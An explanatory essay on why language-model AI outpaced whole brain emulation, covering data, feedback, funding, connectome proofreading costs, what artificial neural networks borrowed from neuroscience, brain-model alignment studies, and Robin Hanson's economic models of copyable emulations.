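By late 2026 the leading language models could write and debug large programs, prove new mathematical theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision. People still dispute whether this counts as human-level AI, partly because some definitions require an AI to do most jobs and others every task. Either way, de novo AI is far ahead of emulation. A language model can write a program that simulates a fly's brain, but Mineault notes that getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem. Januszewski and Jain, who map brains at Google, write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

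The usual explanations, all partly true, are that AI had better data, quicker feedback, paying customers and less physical work to do. Money is the most visible difference today, but it seems to have been more a result of AI's lead than its original cause.

### Data

People had put a huge amount of text online before anyone trained a large language model on it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the large 2023 worm dataset, multiplying neurons, worms, seconds of recording and images a second gives:

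$$150 \times 60 \times 960 \times 1.7 \approx 1.5\times10^{7}\ \text{readings}$$

That is about one reading for every million tokens in Llama 3's training data. A reading and a token don't carry the same amount of information, but the gap is so large that it would remain under almost any conversion between them.

Neural recording has improved quickly. Schons reports that electrodes in the 1980s sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, while microscopes can now sample a million cells 20 times a second, a 20,000-fold gain. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would require another 700-fold increase, and doing the same in a person would require an increase of about 860,000-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, recording every neuron in a mouse would take roughly another 24 years to achieve,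 even if no physical limit prevented it.

Existing text can't be the whole explanation, because some trained networks did well without it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. For both AlphaZero and language models, each extra example took almost no effort to obtain, whereas emulation researchers have to get their examples from living animals and dead tissue.

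### Feedback and speed

Software scores a language model at every step of training. Developers can try an idea on a small model and often know within hours whether it helped. Even a bad model scores measurably better than a worse one, so developers can improve it long before it is useful.

Emulation researchers have some partial tests, such as whether a fly model predicts feeding or how well a network forecasts a zebrafish's brain activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and behaviour, the obvious candidate, is a poor one. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues conclude from their worm-fly hybrid that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing its biology.

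Language models have the same ambiguity. Many different sets of parameters could predict text about equally well, but nobody needs to know whether any of them resembles what happens in a writer's head, because users just want the text. An emulation has to produce the right output by the right mechanism, and a single score rarely measures both. This probably matters more than the difference in how often researchers get a score.

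Physical work slows the feedback further. The male fly connectome took a partnership of about a decade, and getting both recordings and a wiring map from one zebrafish took hundreds of attempts. Training a leading AI model can also take months, and building a data centre takes years, but AI researchers can run thousands of small, cheap experiments before committing to a large one. A neuroscientist who chooses the wrong stain may have to start again with another animal.

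### Parameters nobody had to specify

Emulation was attractive in 2008 mainly because it seemed to need knowledge of the brain's parts but no theory of intelligence. Training removed that advantage, since the developers of language models also know how the parts behave without knowing how the whole system thinks. They didn't have to discover how the parts behave, because a programmer chose the line of arithmetic that each artificial neuron follows. Emulation requires someone to discover the rules that biological neurons follow, including how their synapses change with learning.

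According to Schons, a mouse-brain model with 10,000 parameters for each neuron would have about 7×10<sup>11</sup> parameters in total, close to the number in the largest AI models of late 2025. Training set the values of the AI models' parameters, so nobody had to measure them or enter them by hand. If engineers had needed to specify each one, language models would be as far away as a mouse emulation, or further.

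Emulation researchers have started to use training too, as in the model of the fly's visual system that learned to detect motion. They benefit less from it because their model has to match a brain that already exists. The fly may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault points out that wiring differs little from one fly to the next and largely determines what a circuit does, whereas learning determines much more of the function of mammalian cortex. A method that works when cells of one type are nearly interchangeable may work less well there.

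Researchers have made some progress in modeling how brains learn. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 Columbia-led study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other evidence. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But the model covers only one circuit, and a person's long-term memory depends on a great many.

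### The roadmap's weak drivers

Sandberg and Bostrom grouped the technologies that emulation needs by who had a reason to pay for them. The last column of the table adds the state of each group in 2026.

| Who pays | Technologies | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial markets | Processors, memory, virtual bodies and surroundings | AI companies own clusters large enough to attempt simple human-scale models, though memory is a bottleneck |
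| Research budgets and niche users | Microscopy, image processing, computational neuroscience | Complete fly maps and a simple working model of the fly's brain |
| Emulation projects themselves | Handling tissue in bulk, scanning large volumes, inferring a cell's behaviour from its image | No complete map of any mammal's brain, and no general way to infer behaviour from structure |

The split predicted the order of progress well, and the main exception supports the reasoning behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom put the automatic identification of synapses and connections in the emulation-specific group, which they thought needed the most help. This task had few funders of its own, but it has since advanced very quickly because brain mappers could borrow neural networks that other people, with many funders, had developed for recognising ordinary images.

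AI had a market at almost every stage of its development. In the 1990s banks used neural networks to read cheques, and later companies used them to recognise speech, translate web pages and choose advertisements. None of these products needed human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that partial results from emulation would also find uses, in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. AI companies reached the first two markets without using results from emulation.

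Emulation research mostly produces knowledge, which researchers tend to give away. For example, anyone can download the male fly connectome. That is good for science, but Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a company would be unlikely to pursue emulation unless it expected to own what it developed. They also thought large investors would wait for solid demonstrations and a plausible route to profit, and no emulation company has offered both.

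Revenue explains the later growth of AI much better than its early success. Many of the important ideas in neural networks came from academics with small grants, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donors. Customers paid for large clusters only after researchers had shown that the method worked.

### Money and people in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, or at most about 5,000 if overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. For AI, Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts infrastructure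 spending by five companies at up to $828 billion. Much of this money is for AI, though some of the data centres it pays for will do other work.

The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The four companies in Chang's figure spend $19 million about every 14 minutes.

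Neuroscience as a whole is much better funded than emulation. *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (The Transmitter, 2025) reports that US National Institutes of Health funding for neuroscience projects more than doubled between 2008 and 2024, before the government began cancelling grants. Most of that money paid for work on disease or particular circuits. The 33 neuroscientists The Transmitter surveyed said they got about 60% of their funding from governments, which makes the field vulnerable to a change in policy.

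Spending in 2026 can't explain why neural networks were ahead before then. When they began to advance faster than brain emulation, the best-known brain simulation project had far more money than the best-known neural network. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many people deep learning worked, in about a week on two consumer graphics cards. The Human Brain Project started the next year with a planned budget of $1 billion.

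This comparison is unfair to emulation in one respect, because the Human Brain Project spent little on the wiring maps and recordings that an emulation needs. Its results are better evidence that money can be wasted than of what a well-designed programme could have done.

### Would AI-scale funding have reversed the order?

The best evidence that money was the limit comes from brain mapping. HHMI, the research charity that runs the Janelia campus, reports that the biologist Gerald Rubin originally estimated that tracing a fly's brain by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, that would cost $500 million. A funder who hired 1,000 tracers in 2008 could in principle have had the map about five years after the images were ready, well before FlyWire finished in 2024. Even the $100 billion budget suggested for a human connectome is only about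 a seventh of Chang's figure for a single year.

The worm is the best evidence on the other side, since nobody has emulated it in the 40 years since its first wiring map. More money for mapping wouldn't have supplied the missing data on how its cells behave. But the best-known attempt to simulate the worm was a volunteer project, so nobody has tested what a few hundred well-paid specialists could do. Some of the tools they would have wanted didn't exist in 2008, such as expansion microscopy, which first appeared in 2015. More money might have led to such inventions sooner, but nobody could have guaranteed when.

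Tracing a human brain raises a further problem. If proofreading a human neuron took 40 hours, Schons's lower figure for a mouse neuron, the whole brain would need:

$$\frac{8.6\times10^{10} \times 40\ \text{hours}}{1{,}800\ \text{hours a year}} \approx 1.9\times10^{9}\ \text{person-years}$$

No budget could pay for nearly two billion person-years of labour, so a human emulation always had to wait for software that could trace neurons almost unaided. The software that comes closest uses trained neural networks. A crash programme in 2008 would therefore have had to develop deep learning or wait for someone else to develop it. Either way, AI researchers would have had the same methods and much of the same hardware.

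Emulation could still have arrived first, because tracing neurons requires AI far less capable than a human. But Google's team released its first fully automated reconstruction of a fly's brain only in 2019. To match the language models of 2026, researchers would have had about seven years to scale up to a human brain, work out how its cells behave and learn, and test the methods on smaller animals. This seems very unlikely with any amount of funding. Funding on the scale of AI's would probably have produced a fly map years earlier, and perhaps a mouse map by now, but emulation would still have arrived after AI unless AI had stalled.

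### What AI can speed up

The male fly map took less than a hundredth of the human work that Rubin had estimated for tracing a fly's brain by hand, mostly thanks to trained networks and better imaging.

Other networks are now trained on proofreaders' decisions. When software breaks a neuron into pieces, a proofreader looks at possible joins and accepts or rejects each one. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a network on 40,000 of these decisions from the male fly project. Only about 20 in every 100 proposed joins were correct. The network selects about 20 of every 100, of which 18 are correct, so a person who checks only those finds 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the work.

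The team then let the network attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons without checking each one, accepting an expected error rate below 3%. This saved about four person-years but raised the connectome's completeness, the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides, by only 1.3 percentage points.

Newer gains are smaller. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tracing tool that cuts manual proofreading time by a third. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) added artificial neuron shapes to the training data, which reduced tracing errors by 4.4%. They say this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain.

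General-purpose language models can also do some of this work. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) reports that they did surprisingly well at identifying segments and repairing neurons that software had split, but struggled to spot places where it had merged two neurons into one. Merge errors are generally harder to fix. Schons says many experts expect to solve proofreading soon, while Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that people could stop doing it in the near term. Given how fast language models have improved since the benchmark came out, the experts Schons spoke to may well be right.

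Free proofreading would remove most of the cost of a connectome. E11 Bio (2024) puts the share at over 95%, although its own figures for a mouse suggest 86 to 95%. It would save less time. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan for a mouse took up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 microscopes. If the other 12 years were all computer work and AI made it 100 times faster, the total would be:

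$$5 + \frac{12}{100} \approx 5.1\ \text{years}$$

A hundredfold improvement in software would therefore make the project only a little over three times as fast. Buying more microscopes would shorten the imaging, but money can't do much to speed up the chemistry, because fixatives have to soak into tissue and gels have to set. Schons adds that many of the necessary skills take years of laboratory practice.

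AI may help more by reducing the number of experiments needed. A good enough model could infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, an approach Schons calls promising and surprisingly underexplored. Researchers would still need living neurons to train and check such a model, and measuring how a mouse's synapses change over a month of learning would still take a month.

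## What artificial neural networks took from neuroscience

Every leading language model is an artificial neural network, a kind of program whose basic design came from ideas about neurons. Someone who expected a brain-based route to human-level AI could therefore claim partial credit, even though nobody built these models by scanning a brain.

Almost any part of an AI system resembles something in the brain, so the claim that artificial neural networks borrowed from neuroscience is too easy to defend without a standard for borrowing. A fair standard is that an idea counts if it came from brain research, engineers adopted it for that reason, and it made a real difference to performance.

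Some ideas meet only part of this standard. Neuroscientists found that certain synapses become harder to change after learning strengthens them, which seems to protect old skills. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes how this finding led to an algorithm that slows learning in the connections that matter most for earlier tasks. The algorithm did borrow from neuroscience, but it never became a routine part of training language models.

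Hassabis and colleagues, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, count psychology and studies of behaviour as neuroscience. That definition is too broad for judging the old forecasts, which expected progress to come from looking inside the brain.

### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described how such a network could learn from feedback. A unit in a modern network still works in much the same way:

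$$y = \varphi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple function $\varphi$, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights stand in for synapse strengths and $\varphi$ for the firing threshold. The formula leaves out spike timing, cell chemistry and nearly everything else about a biological neuron. Shimon Ullman (2019) called this approach "highly reductionist".

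Artificial neural networks are the clearest case of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* points out that neuroscience supplied the idea that networks of simple elements could do the computing behind intelligence, which wasn't always obvious. In the 1980s most AI researchers were still writing programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules. But AI borrowed only what biologists knew in the 1940s.

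### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that responded to light in one small part of the visual field, and later described others that seemed to combine the signals of several such cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two kinds of cells. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, has the same basic design.

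Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, accepts that the visual cortex inspired these convolutional networks, but notes that one of their most useful features contradicts the biology. A convolutional network uses one shared set of weights to detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded varied in shape, and the area each responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field.

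Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a network has to learn. A 5 by 5 pixel filter fits into a 28 by 28 pixel image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If each position had its own weights, the network would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 of them, but with sharing it learns 25. Engineers took the idea of layers and small local filters from neuroscience, and made the networks easier to train by ignoring some of the biological data.

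### Learning from rewards

Temporal-difference learning is a method for learning to predict rewards. After each step, the program compares its new prediction with its old one:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the program predicts from situation $s$ onwards, $r$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta_t$ is positive, things are going better than predicted, so the program raises $V(s_t)$. If a chess program suddenly predicts a win, it can therefore revise its estimate for the previous position without waiting for the game to end.

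Hassabis and colleagues trace temporal-difference learning to experiments on animals, which can learn to respond to a signal that only predicts another signal. Gershman thinks the inspiration was weak. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published accounts of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the second used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had worked out in between. Gershman argues that if the experiments had pointed clearly to the algorithm, Sutton and Barto would probably have found it in 1981. That seems a little harsh, since an experiment can lead researchers to the right question without showing them the answer.

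The famous link to the brain came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that neurons that release dopamine fire in a pattern resembling $\delta$. Their firing rises when a reward is better than expected and dips when an expected reward fails to arrive. Animal behaviour had influenced the algorithm, which then helped neuroscientists interpret dopamine. *The neurobiology of deep reinforcement learning* (Gershman and Ölveczky, 2020) describes influence in both directions.

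Experience replay has a similarly mixed history. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored past moments of play and learned from them again later, because learning only from runs of nearly identical moments makes training unstable. Hassabis and colleagues say the method was directly inspired by a theory of memory in which the hippocampus records an experience quickly and replays it during rest, so that the cortex can learn it slowly. The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind to use experience replay, but the version they cite dates from 1995, and the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the method in 1992 to get more learning out of each trial.

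### What language models are made of

Backpropagation uses calculus to calculate how training software should adjust each weight, working backwards from the error in the output. Paul Werbos described it for networks in 1974, and it became popular in the 1980s. Hassabis and colleagues point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it meant for AI. People who studied the brain therefore helped to spread the method, but they didn't find it in the brain. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, calls the standard version biologically implausible. The usual objection is that the correction to one connection depends on the strengths of connections further along, and neurons have no known way of sending that information back.

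Attention has a looser link to neuroscience. The eyes and brain focus on one part of a scene at a time, which inspired networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues applied attention to translation. Bahdanau has said that the idea came from school translation exercises, in which the eyes move back and forth between two texts, so its source was an observation about people rather than brain research.

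The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is built almost entirely around attention. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, $q$, $k$ and $v$, and then mixes information from the other tokens it can see:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ and $k_j$ are similar, so token $i$ draws most on the tokens relevant to it. During training the network does this for every token at once, whereas biological attention saves effort by processing less. The transformer also dropped recurrence, the loops that feed a network's activity back into itself, although the cortex is full of them. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, attribute the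 design to the strength of graphics chips at doing many calculations in parallel.

| Idea | Link to brain research | Role in language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial neuron | Causal | Used throughout |
| Convolutional network | Causal for the layout, but shared weights contradict the biology | Small; mainly for images |
| Temporal-difference learning | Loose, through animal behaviour; dopamine came afterwards | Some forms of later training |
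| Experience replay | Loose; the engineering version is older than the theory cited | Small |
| Backpropagation | None in origin | Almost all training |
| Attention and the transformer | Loose for attention, none for the parallel design | Core of the design |

The artificial neuron is the only entry that clearly meets the standard and is also essential to language models.

### How much credit neuroscience deserves

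Hassabis and colleagues give a general reason to expect more influence from neuroscience than this. Very few of the enormous number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, and the brain is the only existing proof that any does. Studying it should narrow the search. It can also help researchers decide when to persist, because an algorithm that performs badly in a computer may deserve more effort if the brain relies on it.

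The second point is probably the best argument for the brain's importance, and a standard that counts only specific borrowed ideas leaves it out. Neural networks performed poorly for decades, and some researchers kept working on them partly because they knew that brains were networks too. It is hard to say how much longer AI would have taken without that encouragement.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. The history they give supports this less than it first appears to, because they describe attention in AI as only "loosely inspired" by the brain and concede that the guidance neuroscience still gives often rests on decades-old findings.

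Gershman argues that ideas mostly flowed into neuroscience from other fields. Neuroscientists can't find a principle in their recordings without a theory of what to look for, and the theories have often come from outside biology, as information theory and Fourier analysis did. Gershman prefers a more modest use of neuroscience. If engineers invent an algorithm and biologists then find something like it in the brain, that is a sign that the engineers are on the right track.

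Events since 2017 support Gershman's view. That year, Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" for reaching human-level intelligence. The transformer appeared the same year, and language models have since improved mostly through more computing power, more data and better training methods. Linsley and colleagues, who study vision and have no obvious reason to play down neuroscience, say that larger networks drove almost all of the progress in the decade after AlexNet.

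Zador and colleagues reported growing doubt that scaling up existing methods would be enough. That doubt has held up poorly for language and mathematics. But they were more interested in whether a machine could match an animal's skill at moving through and handling the physical world, which performance on text doesn't measure. They also made a good point about energy. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Gershman once suggested to the directors of a new Harvard institute that they limit its computers to the power of a light bulb if they wanted AI inspired by biology, but they didn't take the advice.

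### How researchers compare networks with brains

Networks might have come to work like brains even if nobody designed them that way. To test this, researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or monkey. They leave the network as it is, unlike the builders of digital twins, and fit only a linear map from its internal activity to the brain recordings:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

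Each row of $X$ holds the network's activity for one sentence or moment, and the same row of $Y$ holds the recorded brain activity. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to overfit the data. The researchers then use $\hat W$ to predict recordings they left out of the fit, and calculate the correlation between prediction and measurement.

As with the digital twin of mouse vision, the score then needs adjusting for noise in the recordings. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) divides it by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same recordings. If a network scores 0.2 and other people's brain activity scores 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.5.

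### Vision

Around 2013 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects contained units that responded to images much as neurons do in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly on the recordings. Training on the right task had achieved more than copying the biology. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that models designed to imitate earlier visual areas performed near chance on a difficult recognition task, and that HMAX, an older brain-inspired model, did only slightly better.

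For a while, artificial neural networks that were better at recognizing images also matched the brain better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported that this trend had stopped, and Linsley and colleagues confirmed it with more data. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, then worsened as accuracy rose further. At the peak, the best networks explained about half the variation in the responses of monkey neurons. One network from 2023 that outperformed people at the task was no better a model of those neurons than a small network from 2019.

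Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks rely on clues that people mostly ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Higher accuracy alone no longer improves a network's match to the brain, but in their experiments, training networks to use the parts of an image that people consider important did.

### Language

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best, a version of GPT-2, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one set. Some people took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, is built to predict the next word.

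*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in the method. The earlier study had split sentences at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both sets. Brain scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. With random splits, a model given only which scans were close together, and nothing about the words, predicted the scans better than GPT-2 did.

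When Feghhi and colleagues then kept whole passages together, GPT-2 explained about 3.4% of the raw variation in the main dataset, averaged over its two experiments. A much simpler model explained 3.2% using only each sentence's length and position in the passage, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that mostly ignored context. By the team's more careful measure, these features accounted for 81% of what GPT-2 explained in one experiment and 90% in the other.

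AlKhamissi and colleagues also used stricter tests, and still found a real match between language models and the brain's language areas. They followed eight models of different sizes through training on about 300 billion tokens. The match peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell, while the models went on gaining general knowledge and reasoning ability. Larger models did not reliably match better. But these brain areas handle language rather than reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a growing resemblance to other parts of the brain.

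Findings differ across studies. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) reports that similarity to brain activity increased with model size and training data across 23 language models. It used a different measure, which compares patterns of similarity between sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that measure worse at distinguishing real sentences from random text. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that the similarity to brain activity rises and falls in phases during training.

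The studies from 2026 make the match look robust but not very informative. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in similar brain areas in all three languages. But features that reflect a word's context didn't consistently predict activity better than fixed word lists, and early and late layers of the models did about equally well. The main models were small and old and processed only one sentence at a time, so the study may understate how much context can add.

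*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much harder test, which required a model to beat several kinds of scrambled or random features and to reproduce relationships between brain areas. None of 146 comparisons passed, but two other results weaken this as evidence against alignment. Only 35 of 414 preliminary comparisons gave a positive correlation, which suggests that the model features were unusually poor predictors. In one of the datasets, one person's brain patterns also failed the test when used as a model of another's.

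A positive result comes from *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), which reports that when a model has parts specialised for different kinds of thinking, those parts best match the corresponding brain systems. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests more directly whether the match matters, by training BERT, an older language model, to match the brain less well. The match dropped significantly in six participants, but how well the model predicted words did not change significantly. Word prediction therefore doesn't seem to depend on resembling the brain, though the model may have lost other abilities.

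Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a match. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should count as brain-like when its internal activity differs from a person's brain activity no more than another person's does.

### Three readings of the old forecast

If the forecast meant that copying a brain would produce human-level AI first, the success of neural networks does not show that it was right. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without reproducing a bird's feathers and muscles.

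A second reading of the forecast is that AI would borrow the brain's algorithms, as Kurzweil expected. This was somewhat more accurate. It fits the early history of image recognition well and game-playing programs less well, but it largely fails for language models, whose training method came from mathematics and whose design suits graphics chips. Bostrom's overtaking argument would also require borrowings from emulation research, but none of the main ones came from there.

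The remaining way to read the forecasts is as a prediction that human-level AI would use large networks of simple units that learn by changing their connections. This was right, and the idea came from neuroscience. But it was already decades old when Moravec and Kurzweil made their forecasts, and it gave no reason to expect that AI would first require better brain science.

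## Economic models of a society of emulations

Hanson expected emulations to transform the economy because people could copy them, along with their skills. That argument depends very little on where the software came from. A lawyer competing with a million copies of a language model is in much the same position as one competing with a million emulations of a colleague. Hanson's economics could therefore be right even though he seems to have been wrong that emulation would come first.

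### How copying lowers the wage

In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no feelings either way about having copies. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a donor, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so the number of lawyers grows until the wage falls to the lowest level that one such upload will accept. Wages would still fall if most uploads refused to copy themselves, as long as the few willing ones didn't agree to keep their price up.

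In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson derived the wage at which making another copy stops being profitable. Let $P$ be the price of a computer that can run one copy, $r$ the interest rate, and $d$ the yearly rate at which such computers get cheaper:

$$w = (r + d)\,P$$

An investor who buys the computer gives up interest of $rP$ a year and loses another $dP$ as its price falls, so the copy has to earn both. Hanson left out electricity and repairs, and if these cost $c$ a year, the wage becomes $(r + d)P + c$.

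Suppose a million lawyers each earn $150,000, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. A computer that runs one copy costs $100,000, $r$ is 5%, $d$ is 35% and $c$ is $5,000. A copy then costs $45,000 a year and at first earns $150,000, so investors keep paying for copies until the wage falls to $45,000.

| | Computer price | Wage | Lawyers at work | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
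| Before copying | – | $150,000 | 1 million | $150 billion |
| After copying | $100,000 | $45,000 | 11 million | $500 billion |
| Two years later | $50,000 | $25,000 | 36 million | $900 billion |
| Four years later | $25,000 | $15,000 | 100 million | $1.5 trillion |

Total pay rises tenfold while each lawyer's pay falls by 90%. If clients had less use for extra legal work, total pay could fall too. A human lawyer earns the same $15,000 as a copy but, unlike the copy, has to buy food with it.

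By the time he wrote *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once scanners had copied 1,000 people. In a 2016 piece also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether that means 1% above subsistence or 50%, a big difference to the workers. Copying would also remove most of the extra pay for talent, because a brilliant mind costs no more to copy than an average one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson concluded that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

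Most of a copy's pay goes on renting its computer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson expected the big winners to be people who own land or the businesses that build, maintain and supply the machines. Their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy. Humans as a group could therefore get richer while their wages collapsed, but someone whose only asset was a law degree would not get richer. Hanson had seen this problem in 1994, when he advised readers to spread their savings across many kinds of asset and thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying.

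### A growth model with copyable workers

The 2001 paper added machine workers to a standard model of economic growth:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

$Y$ is output, $A$ is general technology, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital. $L$ is labour, which includes both people and any machines that can replace them. Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a rate of about 0.347 a year. Before machines can replace people, output grows by 4.3% a year. Afterwards, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, so its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02 and growth becomes:

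$$\frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} \approx 0.45$$

At that rate the economy doubles every 18 months. Hanson also tried a version in which customers still want people for some jobs, such as personal service. If those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and human wages rise with the economy.

He called these estimates conservative, partly because general technology improves no faster after the change than before it. But the model also assumes that builders can produce any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out, and these assumptions aren't conservative. In another version, technology improves with production experience. Reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive is a reason to think growth could change a great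 deal, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

### Doubling in weeks

Hanson's more famous forecast, that the economy would double in weeks, rests mainly on history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The hunting economy doubled about every 230,000 years, the farming economy about every 900, and the industrial economy about every 15. The 2008 article estimated that growth sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. It concluded that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

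Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Hanson's range instead requires a starting doubling time of about six years, which is what his preferred 1998 model gives for industry once it fully takes over. That model implies a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler model, which just adds the eras together, fits the data almost as well but allows anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson has since put the forecast more loosely. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition within the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

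Hanson thought machine workers were the most likely cause because such a big jump in growth has to affect nearly everything. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital cheaper, and he put that capital at under 10% of American output. Factories can also make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. *The Age of Em* adds an estimate based on 3D printers, some of which can print half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson assumed for the rest of the book that the economy doubles every month.

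In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. A printer may copy itself in five weeks, but a new factory also needs land, raw materials and planning permission, and people working at human speed would have to do any essential job that emulations did badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same point about AI in general, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

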